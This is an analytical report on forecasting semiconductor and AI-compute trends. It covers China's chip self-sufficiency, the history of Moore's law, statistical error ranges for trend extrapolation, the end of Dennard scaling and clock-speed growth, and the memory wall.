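China's chip output grew quickly during most of the years when it was missing its self-sufficiency targets. Between 2014 and 2021, the value of chips made in China rose 2.8-fold, from $11.2 billion to $31.2 billion. The Chinese market meanwhile grew 2.3-fold, so the self-sufficiency rate rose only from 14.5% to 17.6%. If the market had stayed at its 2014 size, 2021 output would have covered about 41% of demand, enough to meet the 2020 target. The 2015 roadmap assumed that demand would grow 8% a year to 2020, but according to TechInsights' figures it grew 12% a year.

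Lower prices can also hide growth in output. Hutcheson reports in *The Chip Insider* that average chip prices in China fell by more than 10% in 2024 because its factories made too many mature chips. A company that makes 10% more chips and sells them for 10% less earns slightly less revenue. Its contribution to self-sufficiency, measured by value, has fallen, although the country could make more chips in an emergency.

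Targets may also be high on purpose. Blaugher and colleagues think officials raised some of them to match broader political goals, and call the chip projections overly optimistic. If officials did raise a target this way, its score reflects how they set it more than how the industry performed. But Blaugher and colleagues judge that China met most of the same plan's goals in about half of the ten industries, including electric vehicles and electrical equipment.

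Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* finds that Chinese companies gained most in industries with high capital needs, a large domestic market (often with state support) or no established world leader. Advanced chips have high capital needs and a large domestic market, but the industry already has established world leaders. Blaugher and colleagues similarly find that China missed its goals where a few strong foreign companies held the specialized knowledge, as in chips and aircraft.

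Mature chips, which are made on 28-nanometre or older nodes for cars, appliances and industrial equipment, were an easier place to start. Chinese companies could buy most of the machines they needed and sell the chips to electronics factories nearby. The state could pay for the plants. By 2024, state-led investment in chips had passed $150 billion, about three times the American funding under the CHIPS Act. A plant that reaches 28 nanometres also has time to raise its yields because it can sell similar chips for years, while one that reaches 7 nanometres is competing with companies that have moved on to 3.

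By 2023, Chinese companies had 33% of the world's capacity for mature logic chips, up from 19% in 2015. Chinese toolmakers met only 9.6% of domestic demand for equipment to make more advanced 20- to 14-nanometre chips. The 2026 plan still lists stable production at 14 nanometres as a goal, along with a 7-nanometre line that uses only Chinese equipment. SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips, but with foreign machines.

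Other Chinese industries have moved up from simple products in the same way. In computer-controlled machine tools, Chinese companies have over 99% of the domestic market for the simplest machines, and their share of the most advanced ones rose from 8% to 16% between 2018 and 2022. Mischer's *Made in China 2025* puts Chinese companies' share of the domestic market for industrial robots at 48% in 2024, short of a 70% target. Blaugher and colleagues find that these companies compete mainly in cheaper models. Since the pattern also appears in industries with fewer export controls, chip controls probably don't explain all of the delay in advanced chips.

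The expansion in mature chips was expensive. In the first half of 2024, SMIC's profit fell 45% from a year earlier, and profit at Hua Hong, another large Chinese foundry, fell 83%. A government that wants a secure supply may accept low profits for years, so they are weak evidence that the expansion will stop.

Rhodium Group finds that China reduced its memory chip imports largely by getting foreign companies to produce the chips in China. These plants protect China against a shipping disruption, but much less against an embargo, since a foreign government could order its companies to stop supplying them.

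For advanced chips, Goldman Sachs forecasts much faster growth from a very low base. It expects China's domestic supply of wafers at 7 nanometres and below to grow 46% a year, according to Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026). Financial News (2026) reports that the bank forecasts supply of 410,000 wafers a month in 2035, against demand for 619,000. The growth rates imply that China made only about 9,000 such wafers a month in 2025 and needed about 129,000.

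Goldman Sachs puts China's shortage of advanced wafers at 92% in 2025 and 34% in 2035, so China could supply 8% in 2025. That 8% is much more useful for judging leverage over AI computing than any of the national rates.

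## Putting an error range on an extrapolated hardware trend

Extending the past trend predicted China's self-sufficiency rate for 2025 slightly better than a specialist forecaster did. Most forecasts of AI compute also start from a trend line, and an analyst who uses one needs to know how far off such extrapolations have been. Moore's law is the best-known trend in chips, but it is considered accurate partly because people changed what it meant.

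### What Moore predicted and what happened

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) extrapolated the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component. Adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper at first, because processing the wafer costs about the same, but eventually defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore plotted this number for several years, using five data points, and found that it doubled every year. He expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

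Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that complexity had roughly doubled every year, as he had forecast in 1965. His data point for 1975 was a 16,384-bit memory chip built from charge-coupled devices (CCDs), which hold data as packets of electric charge. According to Mollick (2006), CCD memories were not yet on the market, and they soon failed because natural background radiation disturbed them. Moore's graph also had no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he could find no products from those years close to the limit of what factories could make. The 1965 forecast was therefore more accurate about what the industry could build than about what it sold.

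The 1975 paper also forecast a slowdown. Moore split the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which left a factor of about 100 from cleverer designs that wasted less space. Little wasted space remained, so he thought better design could add at most another factor of four. He concluded that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

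Mollick finds that Moore predicted the new rate correctly but overestimated the level. Moore had expected CCD memories to use up the last of the wasted space over several years. When CCD memories failed, the slowdown came almost at once.

Moore also expected chips with several million components within ten years. This forecast is harder to score because memory chips pack transistors more densely than processors do, so the date it came true depends on which kind you count. Intel's Pentium processor had nearly 5 million transistors in 1995, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

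By the early 1980s, people in the industry used Moore's law to mean the density of memory chips, and later versions referred to processor speed. These measures can change separately. Intel's 486 processor went from 20 million instructions a second in 1989 to 41 million in 1991 with the same number of transistors. Mollick measured 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months. The popular press usually gives 18 months, but none of the writers he asked could trace that figure to a source. Over ten years, density would grow about 100-fold at the 18-month rate and about 25-fold at the 26-month rate.

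### How the forecast became a schedule

From 1992 to 2015 the chip industry published a shared roadmap, known for most of that time as the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). IEEE, an engineers' association, has run its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), since 2016. The roadmaps identify problems years ahead so that researchers and equipment suppliers have time to solve them. In 1998, for example, the roadmap set out three major changes to the transistor. Chipmakers achieved strained silicon in 2003, new gate materials in 2007 and a fin-shaped design in 2011.

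A roadmap like this helps its own forecasts come true, because a toolmaker that believes the schedule will try to have its machine ready when chipmakers need it. But this effect can't explain the whole record, since memory chips had kept a steady pace for over a decade before the first roadmap.

Mollick gives much of the credit to competition from Japan. Before Japanese companies entered the market, a few late American companies could delay a whole generation of memory chips. American companies were late again with 64-kilobit chips because they tried techniques meant for the next generation. Japanese companies improved their existing design and reached the market almost two years earlier. After that, a company that fell behind the expected pace could lose its market, and trying to move faster was also risky.

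A trend that companies sustain in this way lasts only while they can pay for it and it remains physically possible. EUV reached production years late even though the industry had planned for it, and companies could not keep raising clock speeds, even with a roadmap, once chips reached power limits.

Node names are a poor basis for a trend line because they no longer match real dimensions. In the IEEE roadmap, a node is half the metal pitch, the distance from one wire to the next where the wiring is tightest. Chips introduced in 2020 had a minimum pitch of 36 nanometres, so IEEE counted them as an 18-nanometre node, while manufacturers called the node 5 nanometres. An analyst who took the manufacturers' label literally and assumed that density rises with the square of the shrinkage would overstate the chips' density about 13-fold. Transistors per square millimetre is a safer quantity to extrapolate.

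### Forecasts that the law would end

Chipmakers once expected printing with light to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some spent heavily on alternatives. In 1975, Moore pointed to electron beams and X-rays as a way to print finer lines. Other engineers kept improving the optical method, and chipmakers still print with light in 2026. The pessimists were probably right that the machines of the day had a limit, but they underestimated how far engineers could improve them.

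Moore's forecast of a slowdown did better because he identified a source of growth that designers had nearly used up. By his own account, he also knew what the industry was developing a year or two before most people did, an advantage most forecasters lack.

Anyone who says Moore's law has ended has to define it. In its 2020 roadmap, IEEE says the law continues "unabated", but it also expects two-dimensional shrinking to reach fundamental limits after 2020, with chipmakers stacking transistors upwards instead. Stacking can keep the law going if it is about transistors per chip, but a law about smaller transistors could end while chips continue to improve.

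### Testing trend lines on many technologies

Moore's law may be famous partly because it held for so long, which makes it a poor guide to how reliable trend lines are in general. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, 62 in all, from transistors to beer. They tested forecasts by hindcasting, which means fitting a trend only to data up to a past year and comparing the forecast with what happened afterwards.

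Two of the six formulas they tested matter most here. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law applies the learning curve to a whole industry's total past production. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

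Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, and they grew for forecasts further ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

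The two laws performed alike because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, so time and total production rose together and their effects were hard to separate in the data. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. Averaging their forecasts therefore gives little protection against a large error.

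### The error formula

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used similar data to work out how wide the error range should be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then made 6,391 forecasts for these technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five past yearly changes.

Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

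y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K, the technology's yearly volatility. A shock permanently changes the level the next year starts from. An ordinary trend line treats a bad year as a temporary departure, which makes long forecasts look more certain than they are. The same model can describe a quantity that grows, such as the number of transistors on a chip.

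To forecast τ years ahead, the analyst takes the average yearly change over the past m years and extends it. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, which adds K²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated average is also uncertain, with variance K²/m, and extending it for τ years adds K²τ²/m. Together they give

error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Suppose K is 0.2, so that a typical shock moves the quantity by about 20%, and the analyst has ten past changes and wants a forecast five years ahead. The variance is 0.2² × (5 + 5²/10) = 0.3, so the standard deviation is 0.55. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.90, each way. Because these are logarithms, the limits of the range are the central forecast multiplied and divided by e^0.90, or about 2.5. If the trend is a doubling every two years, the central forecast is 5.7-fold growth, and the range runs from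 2.3-fold to 14-fold.

Even that range is too narrow, for two reasons. The analyst has to estimate K from the same ten changes, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.83. Shocks also tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress often precedes another. In the hindcasts, squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond matched those errors by adding a persistence parameter of 0.63 to the model. They chose that value to fit the errors, while direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25. The correction therefore still needs testing on new data.

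The table gives 90% ranges with m = 10, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates of K for the cost of transistors and DRAM. The corrected figures are approximate because Farmer and Lafond's formula is less exact for short histories.

| Years ahead | K = 0.2, simple formula | K = 0.2, corrected | Transistors (K = 0.24), corrected | DRAM (K = 0.38), corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 times either way | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
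| 5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 12 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 14 | 63 |

DRAM costs fell 36% a year on average in this data. If that trend continued for five years, the cost would fall to about a tenth of today's, but the 90% range runs from less than 1% of today's cost to about 25% above it. Using 36 past changes instead of ten narrows that range from a factor of 12 on either side of the central forecast to a factor of about 7.5. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts kept improving as they used more history, up to 16 years, the longest history available for enough of their technologies.

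They also found that faster-improving technologies are more volatile, with K roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the natural log of the yearly improvement factor. By that rule, AI chips would have a K of about 0.32 if their computing speed per dollar keeps rising 49% a year.

Wide ranges also make a slowdown hard to detect. If a quantity that doubled every two years starts to double every three, after five years it will be 1.8 times lower than the old trend implied. That is still within the 2.5-fold range of the simple formula, so five years of results would not settle whether the trend had changed.

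### What the formula leaves out

If the conditions behind a trend change enough, the trend will fall outside any of these ranges. An analyst in 1975 who extended Moore's yearly doubling for ten more years, with K at 0.2, would have given a range of a factor of 4.4 either way, or 8.8 with the corrections. If the number of components had then doubled only every two years, the forecast would have been 32 times too high.

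Farmer and Lafond reply that their data include several such breaks and that the forecasts still worked well overall. Their evidence is thinner for chips, because 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals and only four are electronic hardware. They also removed 13 technologies, including nuclear power, because the full records showed no significant improvement, which a forecaster at the time would not have known. Even among the technologies they kept, progress tended to fall slightly short of forecasts made more than 11 years ahead.

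The analyst can also extrapolate the wrong quantity. An accurate forecast of transistor counts would not have predicted the doubling in the 486's speed, and it would not help someone who needs to know how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory.

Finally, the formula treats time as the cause of progress, although progress depends on companies' spending. Around the fiftieth anniversary of Moore's law, the public radio station WFDD reported that Intel had spent $11 billion on research and development the previous year and another $10 billion updating its factories. Without such spending, transistors would not keep shrinking on schedule.

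Comparing Moore's law with Wright's gives a rough idea of the risk. Suppose costs have fallen 20% a year while total past production grew 40% a year. Under Wright's law, costs then fall about 37% with each doubling of total production. If that growth slows to 10% a year, costs will fall only 6% a year under Wright's law, but still 20% under Moore's. After five years the two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.2. An analyst who doubts that AI spending will keep growing should report both.

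### Scoring forecasts of AI compute

Extrapolating a short trend in the computing power used to train AI models can produce large errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) cites a finding by Amodei and Hernandez that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the growth for leading models since 2010 at four- to sixfold a year. If growth after 2018 was in that range, extending the earlier trend for five years would have given an estimate 26 to 200 times too high.

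Longer forecasts of AI compute have done better on hardware than on software. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used trends in spending and computing prices, among other things, to estimate when AI might match human abilities. Tom Davidson published an update in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* scores both forecasts using a 2025 report card by John Crox. Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and the price of computing but left out the growing length of training runs.

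Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, the yearly reduction in the computing needed for a given result. They expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year. Their forecasts implied that computing and algorithms combined would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the actual growth was 10.7-fold. Over five years that difference compounds to a factor of about 230, while the error in computing alone compounds to a factor of less than 4.

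Astral Codex Ten also cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who criticised the model as overconfident because it used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. An error range on the hardware trend alone would not have fixed this, since most of the error came from algorithms.

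*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives ranges for the number of AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. When its researchers ran their method on 2020 to 2023, all twelve of their 90% ranges for fixed thresholds contained the actual count. That record overstates the support for the method, because four of the twelve were forecasts of exactly zero models in years when there were none. If the other eight ranges were independent and each had only a 75% chance of being right, all eight would still be right about one time in ten. The researchers also already knew the counts for those years, which they couldn't know when publishing a forecast in advance.

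Forecasts of training compute are becoming harder to score because companies have stopped disclosing how much they use. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 AI systems and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed 2026 system in the sample. Forecasts of chip sales and data-center spending are easier to check, since large public companies have to report their revenue and investment.

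## Checking the physics behind a trend, with clock speed as the test case

An error range based on past forecasts can't show whether a particular trend depends on something that is about to run out. For that, an analyst has to work out what keeps the trend going. Processor clock speed is a good case to practise on because it rose for decades, then levelled off within a couple of years, and some of the industry's leading experts had made dated forecasts of how much further it would go.

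### What sets the clock speed

A processor works in steps, paced by a regular electrical signal called the clock. A 3-gigahertz (GHz) processor takes 3 billion steps a second. In each step, signals pass through chains of logic gates, which are small groups of transistors that each do one simple operation. The next step can't begin until the slowest chain has finished. If each gate takes 20 trillionths of a second and the longest chain has 16 gates, a step takes 320 trillionths of a second and the clock can run at about 3.1 GHz.

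Engineers can therefore speed up the clock by making the gates faster or the chains shorter. Smaller transistors make the gates faster, while shorter chains require pipelining, which splits a job into more steps with less to do in each. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), a chapter of the industry's shared roadmap, reports that clock speed had doubled with every generation of chips, and that each method had contributed a factor of about 1.4.

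Pipelining could not contribute for much longer. The longest chains had shrunk from the equivalent of 32 standard gates at the 180-nanometre node to 26 at 130 nanometres, and ITRS considered 16 a practical minimum. Going from 26 to 16 would give a one-time increase in clock speed by a factor of 1.6. ITRS's 2003 edition lowered the minimum to 12, which would raise that factor to 2.2. Pipelining may also have mattered less than the roadmap suggests, since going from 32 gates to 26 adds only 23% to the clock speed. TU Wien's *CPU clock speed*, which compares the last chips made on each process, finds that longer pipelines did not have a very pronounced effect.

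### Dennard scaling

Faster gates were the more durable source of growth, but they had to stay cool. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor so that it runs faster without producing more heat per unit of chip area. Their rule, Dennard scaling, follows from the equation for the power a circuit uses when it switches:

P = C × V² × f

C is the capacitance (the electric charge the circuit stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Switching a circuit on and off once uses C × V² of energy, and the circuit can do this f times a second. Gropp's version in *Lecture 15* also multiplies by the share of circuits that switch in a given step, which makes no difference here if that share stays the same.

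Suppose engineers multiply every dimension of a transistor by 0.7. Its capacitance falls to 0.7 of the old value and its area to 0.49. If they multiply the voltage by 0.7 as well, the transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7). The table shows what happens to power in that case and in two others.

| Change per generation | Voltage × 0.7 (Dennard scaling) | Voltage unchanged | Voltage × 0.85 and clock × 2 (the pattern before 2001) |
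|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Clock speed | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2.04 | 2.06 |

Under Dennard scaling, power per unit of area stays constant, so engineers could repeat the scaling indefinitely. If the voltage stays fixed, power per unit of area roughly doubles each generation, so after five generations the chip produces over 30 times as much heat per square millimetre.

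The last column uses the changes that ITRS gives for past generations. Processor makers had lowered the voltage less, and raised the clock speed more, than Dennard's rule called for. Power per unit of area had been doubling for years while the clock speed rose smoothly. This was possible because early processors ran cool, and makers could add heat sinks and fans as the chips got hotter. They were using up the room for extra heat, much as memory designers had used up the wasted space that Moore identified in 1975.

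### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a level called the threshold voltage. Its switching speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, engineers have to lower the threshold too.

But a transistor below its threshold still leaks a small current, which grows exponentially as the threshold falls. If leakage rises tenfold for every 0.1 volts taken off the threshold, one generation of Dennard scaling, which lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.28 volts, raises leakage about 16-fold. A second generation takes it to about 110 times the original. Making the transistor smaller doesn't help, because the rate at which leakage grows with each drop in threshold depends mainly on temperature. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs a change of at least 0.06 volts for each tenfold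 change in leakage.

Leakage uses power even when a transistor is idle, and Gropp describes it as a baseline of power per transistor that doesn't shrink with the transistor. Small differences between chips made the problem worse. Slides by the engineer Naffziger (2006) show chips whose top speeds differed by a factor of 1.25 but whose leakage differed by a factor of more than 3. The slowest gates set a chip's speed and the smallest gates set its leakage, so a threshold voltage that suited one chip could be far too low for another.

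Engineers therefore largely stopped lowering the voltage. ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) put the supply voltage of high-performance chips at 1.1 volts in 2001 and projected 0.7 volts by 2007. According to ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007), the voltage was still 1.1 volts in 2007. Because switching power depends on the square of the voltage, a chip at 1.1 volts uses about 2.5 times as much of it as the same chip at 0.7 volts.

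### The forecasts and the outcome

In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, expected processors to have 10 billion transistors and run at 30 GHz by 2010. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) calls the prediction understandable, because clock speeds had doubled nearly every 18 months since the late 1980s. It also says that extending this trend to 2010 gives about 10 GHz, but that arithmetic is wrong. Doubling every 18 months from the roadmap's 2.3 GHz for 2002 gives more than 90 GHz. To reach 30 GHz, speeds had to double only every 26 months, so Gelsinger was already assuming a slowdown.

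Other forecasts were lower but still too high. The engineering text *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, written when the fastest processors ran slightly above 3 GHz, predicted that processors would reach 10 GHz within five years.

The roadmap is a better test because its successive editions give figures for specific years. Its published tables show a smaller drop in assumed growth than some accounts describe, which have it falling from 41% a year in 2001 to 4% in 2013. Speed grows 31-fold in ten years at 41% but only 1.5-fold at 4%. The tables' figures are in GHz, and those for the 1999 edition come from Design & Reuse (2001).

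| Edition | Growth per year | Speed for 2005 | For 2010 | For 2013 | For 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 19% | 4.2 | – | – | – |
| 2001 | 32% to 2005, then 17% | 5.2 | 11.5 | 19.3 | 28.8 |
| 2007 | 8% | – | 5.9 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| 2013 | 4% | – | – | 5.5 | about 6.2 |

The 4% is correct, and ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2013) lists it with the clock-speed figures. But 41% a year means doubling every two years, the older pace that the 2001 edition had already rejected. Andrew Kahng, who helped run the roadmap's working group on chip design, confirms the later steps in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*. He writes that the rate was cut to 17% in 2001, when the group tied clock speed to transistor speed, and to 8% in 2007.

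The 2001 edition had also raised the forecast for 2005, from about 4.2 to 5.2 GHz. Intel released a 3.8 GHz processor in November 2004, and clock speeds then barely moved, so the older forecast was much closer. According to Gropp, the roadmap's forecasts in 2006 still reached 20 GHz by 2012.

One low forecast came close. Slides by an Intel engineer, Rusu (2001), include a roadmap that gives 2.7 GHz for 2008, and also state that frequency doubles each generation. The forecast was probably close by luck, because 2.7 GHz was the speed for signals that cross the whole chip, while the table above gives the speed of local circuits.

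Gropp reproduces historical data showing that microprocessor clock speeds levelled off near 3 GHz from 2004, and puts the practical limit at around 4 GHz since 2006. Some specialised chips ran faster, including an IBM mainframe processor at 5.5 GHz in 2012. But Semiconductor Engineering found that ten years after a 3.8 GHz chip appeared, no standard commercial processor had reached twice that speed.

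An early sign of trouble was that a new manufacturing process no longer brought a faster clock. TU Wien notes that the gains from the 90-nanometre process came late, so companies kept releasing faster chips on the older 130-nanometre process. In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, its planned successor to the Pentium 4, and in October it dropped a 4 GHz version of the Pentium 4. The next year it began selling processors with two cores, each able to run its own program.

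The power equation explains why extra cores were attractive. Two cores at half the frequency and half the voltage can do as much work as one, and ITRS calculated in 2001 that they would use a quarter of the switching power. Leakage makes halving the voltage unrealistic, but a smaller cut still helps. If the frequency and voltage both fall by 20%, each core uses 0.8³, or 51%, of the original power. Two cores then use about as much power as the original core and can do 1.6 times the work.

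Extra cores speed up a program only if programmers can divide the work between them. A program that can't be divided runs 20% slower on the new chip. AI calculations are very easy to divide, and AI accelerators take the same approach much further, with thousands of cores. Nvidia's H100 runs at about 2 GHz, roughly half the clock speed of a desktop processor. A forecaster who judged progress in computing by clock speed would have missed almost all of the growth in AI computing power.

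### Whether engineers could have seen it coming

The physics was already known. Dennard's 1974 paper says that leakage below the threshold voltage doesn't scale as desired. In 1995 Dennard, Davari and Shahidi explained in detail why the threshold voltage could not keep falling, and judged the problem manageable through 2004, the last year they covered.

In 1999 Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, showed a conference a chart of power per unit of area. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the chart compared processors with a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun. Gelsinger used the same comparisons at a conference in February 2001, a year before he predicted 30 GHz. He evidently knew that power density was a problem and expected engineers to solve it.

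The roadmap treated heat as a limit before 2007, although critics point out that it didn't list maximum power as a separate reason for slower clocks until that year. The 2001 tables include a row for maximum allowable power. The 2003 edition and ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) both say that the limits of affordable cooling discourage very deep pipelining. In 2007 the working group went further and lowered the clock-speed forecast itself to keep power under a fixed limit. The size of that limit is unclear, since Kahng gives 130 watts per chip and ITRS gives 200.

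Anyone could have found the inconsistency in the 2001 tables. Capacitance per transistor is proportional to the transistor's size, L, and the number of transistors per unit of area is proportional to 1/L². Power per unit of area is therefore proportional to

V² × f / L

In the tables, clock speed rises 17-fold from 2001 to 2016, voltage falls from 1.1 to 0.4 volts and the node shrinks from 130 to 22 nanometres. Together these changes raise power per unit of area about 13-fold. But the tables allow a high-performance chip's power to rise only from 130 to 288 watts, a factor of 2.2, with no change in chip area. The clock speeds and the power limit could not both be right, even if the voltage fell as planned. This check is rough because it treats the whole chip as busy logic, while much of a processor is memory, which switches less. But in 2001 ITRS found a larger overshoot, with chips designed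 in the usual way exceeding their power limits by more than 20 times by the end of the period.

The 2003 edition of ITRS lowered that excess to nearly four times. Much of the reduction seems to have come from raising the assumed cooling capacity from 50 to 200 watts per square centimetre. The 2007 edition put the figure for high-performance chips at only 64, close to the original assumption. An analyst who compared the 2001 and 2003 editions would have seen the problem appear to shrink, although the main change was in the cooling assumption.

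The roadmap included clock speeds that would have made chips too hot to cool because its numbers were partly targets for researchers and suppliers. Kahng admits that actual speeds were visibly flattening by 2007, but the group felt that a forecast of no growth would discourage work on transistors and circuits that other products needed. To fit 8% annual growth within a constant power limit, the group had to assume that the share of circuits switching at any moment would fall 5% a year, a reduction Kahng calls "magic". Over fifteen years, that share would have to fall by more than half.

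Some readers treated these targets as data. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart from Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, combines historical figures for 1976–1999 with roadmap figures for 2001–2016. The later part of the curve shows what the industry hoped to build, so it is not evidence that the trend would continue.

Gelsinger had some reason to be optimistic. Engineers around 2000 faced a second leakage problem, in which current passed straight through the insulating layer at the transistor's gate because the layer had become so thin. The 1999 roadmap listed no known solution for several such obstacles, but Intel solved this one in 2007 with a new insulating material. Leakage below the threshold followed from temperature, which a new material could not change. Both problems were well known in 2000, but it took some knowledge of the physics to see that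 gate leakage was much more likely to be solved.

### A test for other trends

A forecaster can check a trend by identifying the physical relation that sustains it and choosing a measurable quantity that would show that relation failing. For clock speed, the relation is between voltage, frequency and transistor size, and the quantity is supply voltage. Supply voltage has to fall to 0.7 of its previous value each generation, but it had been falling only to 0.85. This was visible by 2001, while clock speed was still rising fast.

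The forecaster can then estimate how much reserve is left. Power per unit of area had been doubling each generation, and under the 2001 tables it could rise 2.2-fold at most. That is enough for about 1.1 generations, or 2 to 3.5 years. On this estimate, clock speed should have stopped doubling in 2003 or 2004, which is about when it did. Such a rough method can't be expected to be this accurate, and the right quantity is easier to pick in hindsight. But even an estimate off by several years would have ruled out 30 GHz in 2010 unless someone found a new way to lower the voltage or remove heat.

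Whether a forecast proves right also depends on which quantity it predicts. ITRS reported in 2013 that transistor counts were still doubling each generation, while affordable cooling had hardly improved. Gelsinger's forecast of 10 billion transistors came true late, since Intel's largest processor in 2010 had 2.3 billion, but chipmakers passed 10 billion within the decade. No processor has come near 30 GHz. A forecast of how fast single transistors could switch would have been more accurate than one of clock speed. According to Gropp's lecture, the roadmap's old curves describe the transistors fairly well, but real processors give up roughly a factor of ten in speed to stay within their power limits. Transistor forecasts also had to be lowered, though. According to Kahng, the roadmap's target for improving transistor speed fell from 17% a year to 13% and then 8% because of leakage.

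The same test works for AI accelerators, because part of the growth in their advertised speed comes from using fewer bits per number. A number needs at least one bit, so engineers can halve today's 4-bit format only twice more. An analyst should therefore forecast the gains from shorter formats separately from improvements in the hardware itself.

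## Looking for the next bottleneck, with memory as the test case

An accurate forecast of processor speed can still mislead, because a processor does nothing while it waits for data. In 1994 two computer scientists at the University of Virginia tried to forecast when memory would start to limit computers' performance. Ordinary computers avoided the worst of what they predicted, but a version of the problem returned with AI.

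### The forecast of a memory wall

A computer keeps most of its working data in DRAM, which is large but slow. It copies recently used data into a cache, a small, fast memory on the processor. If the processor finds what it needs in the cache (a hit), it carries on almost at once, and if not (a miss), it has to wait for DRAM. Wulf and McKee (1994), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, wrote the average time to get a piece of data as

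t_avg = p × t_cache + (1 − p) × t_memory

where p is the share of requests that hit. They measured time in processor cycles, the steps of the clock, and made assumptions that favoured the cache. It always answered in one cycle, and it missed only when a program asked for something for the first time, which they put at 1% of requests. A trip to DRAM took four cycles. Processors were getting 80% faster each year and DRAM only 7%, so the length of that trip in cycles would grow 68% a year.

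| Year | Cycles for a trip to DRAM | Average cycles per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | 54 | 1.5 |
| 2005 | 726 | 8.3 |
| 2010 | about 9,800 | 98.8 |

At least one instruction in five uses memory. Once the average memory request takes more than five processor cycles, a program's running time depends only on memory speed, and a faster processor no longer shortens it. Wulf and McKee called this point the memory wall and predicted that computers would reach it in less than a decade. Their figures imply it would happen around the end of 2003. Even a cache that missed a fifth as often would have delayed it by just three years, because the gap between processor and memory speed was growing exponentially.

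They wrote that every earlier prediction that computers would stop improving had failed because of an unstated assumption, and that their own forecast was "probably wrong too".

### Why ordinary computers escaped the worst

If the 2010 figure had been right, a typical program would have run about 20 times slower than its processor allowed. Most software did not slow down nearly that much. HPCwire's *Up Against the Memory Wall* (2008) credits caches, which grew from kilobytes to megabytes and came to have three levels. Caches cannot be the whole explanation, because Wulf and McKee had already assumed a perfect one. But real caches missed more often than a perfect cache would, so enlarging them could still help.

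*The Memory Wall Fallacy*, a critique of the 1994 argument, says its main mistake was assuming a fixed cache miss rate. Suppose a program uses each number it loads 100 times. If only the first use misses, the miss rate is 1%. With 1,000 uses per number, the rate falls to 0.1%. Caches also fetch data in blocks, so one miss can bring in several numbers that the program is about to need.

The equation also counts waiting time as if the processor sat idle until the data arrived, but engineers designed processors that could work on later instructions, or on another program, in the meantime. The 80% yearly growth in processor speed ended when clock speeds levelled off around 2004. The gap between processor and memory speed doubles every 16 months if processor speed grows 80% a year, but takes six years to double if it grows 20%.

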